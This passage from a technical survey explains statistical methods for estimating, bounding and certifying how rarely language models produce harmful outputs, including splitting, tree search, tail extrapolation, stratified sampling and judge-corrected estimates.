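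Because every sample comes from the original model, the tester can reuse a run after broadening the definition of failure. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off from 5 to 3, the importance-sampling estimates were about 60% too low, while the weighted ensemble's estimates were off by between 1% and 14%. As with importance sampling, one-twentieth of the estimate is a lower bound on the prompt's failure probability at 95% confidence, but there is no matching upper bound.

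### Splitting in activation space, and how to score an estimate

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a language model's last-layer activations, which vary continuously and so allow small steps. They use Wu and Hilton's benchmark from the previous section, in which a "failure" means that a small model ranks a particular token first. The score is the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token. The program runs the model on 65,536 prompts, fits a probability distribution to the activations, and does all the splitting within that distribution. It keeps about 40% of 2,000 samples at each stage and gives every sample 900 steps. These steps need only the model's output layer, and the program reuses the same 65,536 full runs for every target token.

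The result is a failure probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one in the tails, where accuracy matters most. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to this mismatch, most clearly for prompts made of hexadecimal characters. Some of the extreme activations may also be ones that no prompt can produce. Parulekar and Liu describe the method as a diagnostic, not a way to certify a model.

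They also propose a better way to grade such estimates when the true probability is known. For a true probability q and an estimate r, their loss is

> loss = q^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, integrated from q to r.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when r is zero, as it often was for importance sampling on this benchmark. The factor in front makes the loss penalise a tenfold error about the same at 10^-5 as at 10^-9. The rule is *proper*, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting their best estimate. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalises overestimates relative to underestimates. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both give a loss of 2.96. With α = 2, the high estimate gives a loss of 1.4 and the low one 6.7.

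The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the lowest on the two-layer model. At α = 2, it had a higher loss than an older method by Wu and Hilton, which recombines parts of observed activations as if they were independent and tends to overestimate rare events. The ranking at α = 2 should matter more to a tester deciding whether to trust a model, because the loss there penalises underestimates more heavily. Even a method that tends to overestimate doesn't guarantee that any single estimate is high enough.

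### Sampling by rewriting

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses *transition path sampling*, another method from molecular simulation. The program cuts a finished answer at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance rule multiplies each answer's normal probability by e^(b × score), so high-scoring answers become more common as the tester raises b. The program then reweights the combined samples from all values of b to recover the original distribution. The model's probabilities cancel in these weights, so the tester needs only the answers and a way to have the model continue a partial one.

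Dorman and colleagues studied 100-token stories that TinyStories-8M generated from one fixed opening, using ten values of b in each direction. One score was a standard index of reading difficulty. Path sampling and plain sampling each had a budget of about 400 million tokens, or 4.2 million stories for plain sampling. Path sampling covered a range of reading difficulty in which plain sampling produced few or no stories, and it estimated probabilities there that were orders of magnitude lower than those plain sampling reached. Many of the hardest texts to read were long repetitions of one syllable, but the model still gave them a high probability.

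No independent reference exists for probabilities this low, so Dorman and colleagues checked their results by comparing estimates from the first half of each run with those from the full run. In the tails, some estimates changed by almost as much as their own size, so they trust those only to the right order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes gradually, because a judge that returns only pass or fail cannot guide the search until it has found a failure.

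### Adding up the failures found

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a guaranteed lower bound on p instead of estimating it. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and an answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The program repeatedly extends the unfinished answer that looks most promising, based on its probability and how closely the model's activations resemble those for known harmful answers. When the judge marks an unfinished answer as harmful, the program adds that answer's probability to a running total and stops extending it.

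The total can never exceed the true failure probability, because no two branches can both happen. The judge must count every continuation of a harmful beginning as harmful. A judge that flags any output containing a forbidden word meets this condition. A bad guide for the search makes the lower bound smaller, but the bound remains valid.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, the tree search on Llama 3.2 3B gave a lower bound of 4 × 10^-7 for the chance of naming certain ingredients of an explosive. Plain sampling with the same budget found no failures, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search's bound refutes a claim that this failure happens less than once in ten million answers, but it is not evidence against a claim of less than once in 1,000. Where failures are common, plain sampling gives much higher lower bounds. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of plain samples failed, which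 gave a Clopper-Pearson lower bound of 2.7%, while the tree search gave 6 × 10^-16.

The search can't certify a model, because the branches it never explored may contain almost any amount of further harm. An upper bound would require showing that most of the probability lies in safe answers, as the verifier BEAVER tries to do. The search's lower bound also covers only a single prompt. Under a prompt distribution D, it raises the lower bound on p only in proportion to that prompt's probability.

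### Extrapolating from the worst prompts seen

Splitting and tree search use queries to look for rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) replace those queries with an assumption about the tail of the distribution. For each test prompt, they find the probability q that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how q rises among the worst prompts and extrapolate the trend to a much larger number of prompts.

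Their main method converts q to the score −ln(−ln q) and assumes a *Gumbel tail*, meaning that beyond some point, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that many distributions behave approximately like this. Suppose one in ten of 1,000 test prompts has a q above 10^-9, one in 100 above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 above 10^-4. These points lie on a straight line on this scale, and the exponent shrinks by a third each time prompts become ten times rarer. Continuing the line gives a q of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. The forecast failure rate, averaged over all prompts, is about one in a million.

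If one prompt in 50,000 belongs to an unknown type that always causes a failure, the true rate is at least 20 in a million. The 1,000 test prompts have only a 2% chance of including one, so the forecast would almost certainly stay the same. The straight line has to hold for prompts worse than any the tester has seen, which the test results can't confirm.

Getting the tail slightly wrong can also cause a large error. Jones and colleagues forecast how often q would exceed a limit that no test prompt had reached, and compared their Gumbel forecasts with ones that assumed a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The Gumbel forecasts were effective in every setting. The log-normal forecasts moderately underestimated the extreme scores and, as a result, severely underestimated how often prompts would exceed the limit.

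The forecast also requires a value of q for each test prompt, and plain sampling can't measure a q of 10^-9. A tester can calculate q for specific outputs from the model's token probabilities, and Jones and colleagues used the probabilities of informative keywords for some forecasts. For harmful answers in general, Angell and colleagues suggest estimating q by importance sampling. The forecast then assumes that the proposal distribution covers every kind of failure and that the tail continues as expected.

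### Access, guarantees and direction of error

None of these methods gives an upper bound on p that holds without an assumption about where failures lie. They differ in the access they need and in what a tester can safely conclude from each.

| Method | Access needed | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting over prompts | Answers only | Estimate | Usually too low if the score misses a kind of failure |
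| Splitting in activation space | Activations and output layer | Estimate for a fitted distribution | Either way; too low if the fitted tail is too thin |
| Weighted ensemble | Continuing partial answers; activations for a good guide | Unbiased estimate, and a lower bound at a stated confidence | Usually too low with a poor guide, occasionally far too high |
| Path sampling | Continuing partial answers | Estimate | Either way if the runs are too short |
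| Tree search | Token probabilities and activations | Certain lower bound for one prompt | Never too high, often far too low |
| Extrapolation | Failure probability of each test prompt | Forecast | Too low if the worst prompts are worse than the trend |

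## Stratified sampling and cheap predictions of failure

A tester can steer queries towards likely failures and still get a guaranteed upper bound, provided that every part of the prompt distribution gets enough testing. Stratified sampling does this by dividing the prompts before testing into non-overlapping groups called strata, for instance by topic or language, and setting the number of queries for each. If stratum k makes up a share w_k of the distribution and X_k of its n_k queries fail, then

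> estimate of p = Σ w_k × X_k / n_k, summed over the strata.

With p_k as the true failure rate in stratum k, the variance of this estimate is

> Σ w_k² × p_k × (1 − p_k) / n_k.

### Dividing the queries among strata

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum a share of the queries equal to its share of the distribution. *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes n_k proportional to w_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)), so larger strata and those with more variable results get more queries. This minimizes the variance of the estimate for a given total number of queries.

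Suppose 90% of prompts are everyday questions, which a model fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% are medical questions, which it fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate, p, is then 0.59%. The table shows how many queries it takes to estimate p with a standard error of one-tenth of its value.

| Allocation | Share of queries on medical prompts | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | about 10% | 16,850 |
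| Proportional | exactly 10% | 16,230 |
| Neyman | 43% | 7,250 |

Proportional allocation saves only 4% because it removes one source of chance, the varying number of medical prompts in the sample. The saving can never exceed the highest failure rate in any stratum, so it is small when failures are rare everywhere. Neyman allocation saves 57%, but the tester has to know the failure rates roughly in advance. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, as long as every stratum gets some queries. Guessing from a small pilot sample is risky because a stratum with no failures in the pilot has an estimated variance of zero, and Neyman's formula, applied literally, would assign it no more queries.

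### Proof and belief

A certificate needs fewer queries if the tester can prove that a stratum is safe, rather than only believing it. At a threshold of 0.1% and δ = 0.05, plain sampling needs 2,995 clean queries. If the tester can prove that the model never fails on the everyday prompts, 299 clean medical queries are enough. If the tester can prove only that the model fails on at most 0.05% of the everyday prompts, 544 clean medical queries are enough.

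A tester who merely believes that everyday prompts are safe still has to sample them. In a test of 299 medical queries alone, a model that fails on 0.1% of each kind of prompt would pass 74% of the time, and a model that fails only on everyday prompts would always pass. With proportional allocation across the two strata, the model most likely to pass without a failure is one that fails equally often in both, so the test again needs 2,995 queries. Giving half of the queries to medical prompts raises the total to 5,390, because the everyday prompts still need 2,695.

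Strata are more useful for a model that sometimes fails. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of medical prompts and never on everyday ones, so p is 0.05%, half the threshold. Without strata, a test that is sure to eventually certify this model needs at least about 19,500 queries on average. With the two strata and about 28% of the queries on medical prompts, that minimum falls to about 9,100, but a flawless model then needs about 3,740 clean queries instead of 2,995. The guarantee holds even if the tester is wrong about where the failures are.

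To get this saving, the tester has to combine the strata efficiently. The simplest approach computes an upper bound for each stratum, with δ divided among them, and adds up the bounds weighted by w_k. This wastes many queries because it allows for every stratum's failure rate being at its upper bound at once. With proportional allocation and no failures, it takes about 7,400 queries for two strata and about 53,000 for ten equal ones.

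Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential stratified inference for the mean*, avoid this problem with betting tests. An overall failure rate of 0.1% could come from many combinations of stratum rates, such as 0.1% in both, or zero on everyday prompts and 1% on medical ones. For each combination, the tester runs a betting test in every stratum and multiplies the resulting wealths. The tester rules out the overall rate only when the product has reached 1/δ for every combination that would produce it. With proportional allocation and bets on zero failures, a tester who sees no failures can certify the model after the same 2,995 queries, however many strata there are.

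Spertus and colleagues developed the method for election audits, in which officials check random paper ballots by hand until they have enough evidence that the reported winner won. The tester may stop sampling in any stratum at any time, but the result covers only the overall rate. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) points out that separate bounds also give a guarantee for each stratum, so they remain the right choice for someone who needs to know that the model is safe specifically on medical prompts.

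The tester also has to define the strata without looking at the results being analysed. Cer-Eval, a 2025 method for evaluating language models, learns its groups of prompts from the same answers it uses to compute its intervals. *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested Cer-Eval on synthetic data and found that its nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16% of the time.

### Correcting a cheap prediction

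Strata are a coarse way to use knowledge about failures. A *surrogate* is finer because it makes a prediction for each prompt. It may be a small model, an automatic judge or a formula fitted to older models' results. Its predictions may be biased, so the tester has to correct their average with a few real results.

Suppose a surrogate predicts 30 failures in a list of 1,000 prompts. The tester queries the model on 100 of the prompts, chosen at random, and finds that the surrogate missed one failure and raised two false alarms. Each prompt had a one-in-ten chance of being chosen, so each error counts as ten. The correction is 10 − 20 = −10, which lowers the estimate from 30 failures to 20, or 2%.

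The general version lets the tester query some prompts more often than others. Let s(x) be the predicted failure probability for prompt x, let F(x) be 1 if the model really fails and 0 otherwise, and let q(x) be the chance that the next query goes to x. For a list of N prompts, one query gives the estimate

> average prediction + (F(x) − s(x)) / (N × q(x)).

The second term, averaged over the random choice of x, is the average of F minus the average of s. The predictions therefore cancel, leaving the true failure rate. This holds for any surrogate, even one that gives random numbers, provided that the tester fixes each prediction before seeing the result and gives every prompt some chance of being queried. Dividing by q(x) works like an importance weight. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*.

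The surrogate's quality affects only the variance, which depends on the errors F(x) − s(x). Suppose a model fails on 20% of prompts, and the surrogate has as many misses as false alarms. A surrogate that is wrong on 5% of prompts then reduces the number of queries needed by 69%, while one that is wrong on 30% almost doubles it. The strongest models often have no better judge available, and a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the labels, according to a result by Dorner and co-workers that Zhou and colleagues cite in their paper on model updates.

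Whether a surrogate can save model calls as well as human labels depends on when its prediction is available. A judge can predict whether an answer is bad only after the model has produced it, so it saves only human labels. Predictions from older models' results are available before the new model has answered anything, so they can save both.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the correction with strata and reports considerably better estimates. This makes sense when a judge is reliable on some kinds of prompt but not others. If the judge's typical error is 0.1 on half of the prompts and 0.5 on the other half, moving labels to the unreliable half by Neyman's rule reduces the number of labels needed by 31%.

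### What a good surrogate does for rare failures

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of prompts, and a surrogate flags 1% of the prompts, and these contain 90% of the failures. This surrogate is excellent by most standards. The model fails on 9% of the flagged prompts and on only about one in 9,900 of the others. Neyman allocation between flagged and unflagged prompts needs about a sixth as many queries as plain sampling to estimate the failure rate p.

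A surrogate helps far less in certifying that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. The tester can't assume that the surrogate flags 90% of a new model's failures, because they might all be among the 99% of prompts left unflagged. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate in that case takes 2,965 queries without a failure on unflagged prompts, compared with 2,995 for plain sampling from all prompts. The worst-case limit still applies, because a surrogate can't predict which prompts will fail if the model fails equally often on all of them. As with strata, the surrogate can save queries when the model does fail sometimes. If the model's failure rate is half the threshold and 90% of its failures are flagged, the smallest possible average number of queries falls from about 19,500 to about 9,000.

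If the tester could rely on the surrogate to catch at least 90% of failures, 32 queries on flagged prompts, all without a failure, would be enough. But checking that figure requires failures of the new model that were found without the surrogate's help. The tester needs at least 29 of them, all caught by the surrogate, to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, finding 29 failures by plain sampling takes about 29,000 queries. The tester could use older models' failures instead, but would then have to assume that the new model fails on the same kinds of prompts.

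### Tuning how much to trust the judge

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, address the risk that a poor judge makes a test slower. Their test is for a prompt distribution, and its guarantee holds at any sample size. It combines a small human-labelled sample with many answers that only the judge has labelled. For each human-labelled prompt x, the bettor bets on

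> ρ × (average judged failure rate on a batch of other prompts) + F(x) − ρ × s(x),

where s(x) is now the judge's verdict on x and ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0 the test ignores the judge, and with ρ = 1 it uses the full correction. The bettor splits the stake among ten values of ρ, and the values that earn more automatically account for more of the total wealth. In an illustration with a failure rate of 10% and a threshold of 12%, Park and colleagues used a finer grid of 100 values. The weight settled near ρ = 0.9 when the judge agreed with humans 99% of the time, near 0.5 for 90% agreement and near 0 for 70%.

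In their main experiment, they compressed Llama-3.1-8B by storing its parameters with fewer bits, and looked for the smallest version that lost at most 10% in performance on a set of trivia questions, with δ = 0.1 and 100 to 300 human-labelled examples. With an accurate judge, the method selected smaller versions than a betting test on human labels alone. With a poor judge, it did about as well as that test, while a variant of the method with ρ fixed at 1 could do worse. They also proved that the method needs no more human-labelled data than either alternative, but the proof holds only in the limit of very small δ.

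At low thresholds the correction can slow the test down even if the judge is perfect. With ρ = 1, the quantity in the formula can reach 2 if the judge flags the whole batch and misses a failure, so the bettor has to keep enough money in reserve to survive that result. For a threshold of 0.1% and δ = 0.05, a flawless model then needs at least 5,990 clean labels, twice as many as in a test that ignores the judge (ρ = 0). Splitting the stake among ten values of ρ reduces this to about 3,980, which is still a third more than in the test without the judge. The method therefore suits thresholds like the 10% in the experiment much better than very low ones.

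### Choosing questions from a fixed set

Much of the recent work on saving queries estimates the score a model would get on a fixed set of questions without asking all of them. A certificate for a prompt distribution instead bounds the model's failure rate on prompts drawn from that distribution. Even if a model passes all 12,000 questions in a set drawn at random from some distribution, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that distribution is still 0.025%. If someone picked the questions by hand, there is no such distribution, so the bound doesn't apply.

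Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, report some of the largest savings. They use older models' results to give each question and each model a short list of numbers, and multiply the two lists together to predict whether the model answers correctly. As the new model answers questions, the program updates the model's list. It favours questions that reveal most about the model early on, and questions whose outcomes are hard to predict later. The correction removes any bias from the predictions.

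They collected results for about 4,400 models on 21,600 questions, built the predictions from the older half of the models, and tested the method on the newer half. It was as precise as random sampling with four to five times as many questions. For example, 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, did as well as 7,515 chosen at random. The savings shrink when there are fewer past results. When they applied predictions from MMLU-Pro to a new benchmark with no results from older models, the gain was at most a factor of 1.32. These figures exclude the extra queries on other models needed to tune the method.

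The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, but they rely on the bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when failures are rare. Wu and colleagues also tried a standard inequality that holds at any sample size. With 1,200 questions, it gave a margin of error of plus or minus 1.57 for a score between 0 and 1. They expect better bounds are possible.

The program's method of choosing questions is also poorly suited to finding unexpected failures. By default, it guarantees each question only one-twentieth of the chance of being asked that it would have under random sampling. If the failures are all on questions that the program rates as safe, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 60,000 queries without a failure, whereas asking every question would take only 12,000.

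Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the same kind of predictions but replaced the approximate intervals with confidence sequences, which let the tester stop at any time. They ran synthetic tests with 500 questions and stopped when the interval was between 5 and 15 percentage points wide. No rule for choosing questions was best in every test, and random choice was often competitive. With a betting test, random choice did much better than a rule designed to make the bettor's wealth grow quickly, even when that rule was given the true success probability of every question. A question that is unlikely to be chosen gets a large weight when it is chosen, so the bettor has to bet cautiously on every question in case that one gives a bad result.

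#### Saving labels on a large pool

In *CELEUS*, the model under test first answers every prompt in a large pool. The method then selects answers to label, favouring those where the surrogate is predicted to be wrong, and updates a confidence sequence after each label. On three pools of 68,000 to 128,000 prompts, it took a median of 3,156 to 5,840 labels to get an interval five points wide, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard betting test with random sampling needed.

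The surrogate accounts for only part of this saving. A version with no surrogate, which picked prompts at random and took account of the labels already collected, needed 37% to 46% fewer labels than the standard test. Adding the surrogate and choosing the prompts cut the remaining number by another 18% to 37%. A fixed-sample interval of the same width needs at most about 1,600 labels, fewer than any of these methods. The extra labels let the tester stop at any time, which is of little use if the tester only wants an interval of a given width.

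*CELEUS* also extends its result from the pool to the prompt distribution by widening the interval to allow for the pool being a random sample. The widening comes from Hoeffding's inequality and adds 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on each side for pools of this size. This addition alone rules out a certificate for 0.1%, however many labels the tester collects. The model would have to answer about 2.2 million prompts to bring the addition down to 0.1 points.

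#### Confident predictions need checking too

Zhou and colleagues found that Neyman allocation can be a bad choice for a test that may stop at any time. Their test, SOLD, checks whether an update changed a model's accuracy by more than a tolerance. The outcome for each prompt is +1 if the update turned a wrong answer into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if both versions were right or both were wrong. Suppose a judge assigns a 99% probability to an outcome of +1. Neyman allocation rarely labels such a prompt, because the predicted variation is small. But the outcome could still be −1, and it would then get an enormous weight because the prompt had so little chance of being labelled. All bets have to stay small to guard against this, so the wealth grows slowly even if the judge is never wrong.

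SOLD instead sets a minimum labelling probability for each prompt, in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the prediction. In simulations with pools of 3,000 prompts, Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average. In the hardest case, the number of labels Neyman allocation needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy increased from 93.3% to 99.9%. SOLD needed 1,535 labels with a judge that was 84.1% accurate and 518 with the best one.

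SOLD also needed fewer labels than random labelling on real data. On updates of language models tested on MMLU-Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, random labelling without a judge took 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD. Random labelling with the judge's correction took only 1.36 times as many, so most of the gain came from the correction rather than from choosing which prompts to label. On updates of question-answering systems, where the judge was weaker, random labelling without a judge took 2.4 times as many labels as SOLD.

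When used to certify a low failure rate, SOLD's rule for minimum probabilities comes close to random sampling. The surrogate predicts a failure probability near zero for nearly every prompt, and any of those prompts could turn out to be a failure, so the outcome could exceed the prediction by about the same amount on each. A bettor who bets as much as possible on a flawless model therefore has to give them all about the same chance of being labelled.

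The table compares the studies. "Any time" means that the guarantee holds whenever the tester stops.

| Study | What the result covers | What it saves | Guarantee | Precision tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Prompt distribution | Human labels | Any sample size | 10% threshold in the main experiment |
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed question set | Model calls and labels | Approximate, for large samples | Intervals from about 240 to 3,000 queries |
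| Hsu and Shekhar | Fixed question set | Model calls and labels | Any time | Intervals 5 to 15 points wide |
| *CELEUS* | Fixed pool, extended to a distribution | Labels | Any time | Intervals 5 points wide |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fixed pool | Labels | Any time | Tolerances of 2 to 10 points |

None of these experiments comes close to certifying a failure rate of 0.1%.

### When the judge makes mistakes

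Without human labels, a certificate covers only failures as labelled by the automatic judge. To make a claim about real failures, the tester has to know how often the judge is wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate this error rate from a small human-labelled sample and adjust the threshold to account for it.

Let t be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. A model exactly at the threshold p0 then gets flagged at a rate of

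> f + (t − f) × p0.

With t = 90%, f = 10% and a threshold of 25%, this is 30%. The tester has the judge label a large sample and certifies the model if the flagged rate is far enough below 30%. The required margin is

> z × √( j(1 − j)/n + p0² × t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − p0)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ ),

where j is the adjusted threshold, n is the number of judged answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real failures and good answers in the human-labelled sample. For δ = 0.05, z is 1.645. The last two terms allow for the uncertainty about t and f. They don't shrink when the judge labels more answers, so the human-labelled sample limits what the test can do.

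In a synthetic test, Feng and colleagues used 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers for a failure threshold of 25%. By their formulas, the benefit of adding the judge at these settings depends strongly on its accuracy. For a model that fails 15% of the time, with 15 failures among the 100 human labels, a test using the human labels alone certifies the model a little under 80% of the time. Adding a judge that correctly classifies 95% of good answers and 95% of bad ones raises this to about 99%. A judge with 90% accuracy on both makes almost no difference, and one with 80% accuracy lowers the power to about 42%. In their experiments, the correction formula from prediction-powered inference usually had more power than this method, but this method explicitly accounts for the judge's two error rates, which helps a tester choose between judges.

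For a threshold of 0.1%, the same approach needs far more human labels than working without the judge. Suppose the judge flags 90% of failures and 1% of good answers. It then flags 1% of a flawless model's answers and 1.09% of the answers from a model at the threshold. Telling the two models apart requires a very precise estimate of f, the rate at which the judge flags good answers. Even with unlimited judged answers, a 50% chance of certifying a flawless model takes about 34,000 human labels, compared with 2,995 without the judge.

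A small human-labelled sample would also give the tester almost no information about t. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers contains no failures in 90% of cases. The theorem allows an additional error that disappears only as the samples grow, although the paper describes its error control as a finite-sample guarantee. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their bell-curve approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

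Asking the judge several times reduces random noise in the scores, but it doesn't help when the judge consistently overlooks one kind of failure. Saha, Wagde and Kveton's *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* shows how to distribute repeated judgements so that answers with the most variable scores are judged most often.

An imperfect judge can still save a lot of human work if it rarely misses a failure. Humans then check only the answers it flags and discard the false alarms. If the judge is known to catch at least 90% of failures, a tester can certify a failure rate below 0.1% after 3,328 model calls without a confirmed failure. If the judge flags 1% of those answers, humans read only about 33. The tester could measure the catch rate by mixing deliberately bad answers into the ones the judge checks, which takes much less work than waiting for the model to fail. The tester must then assume that the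 model's own failures are as easy for the judge to spot as the planted ones.
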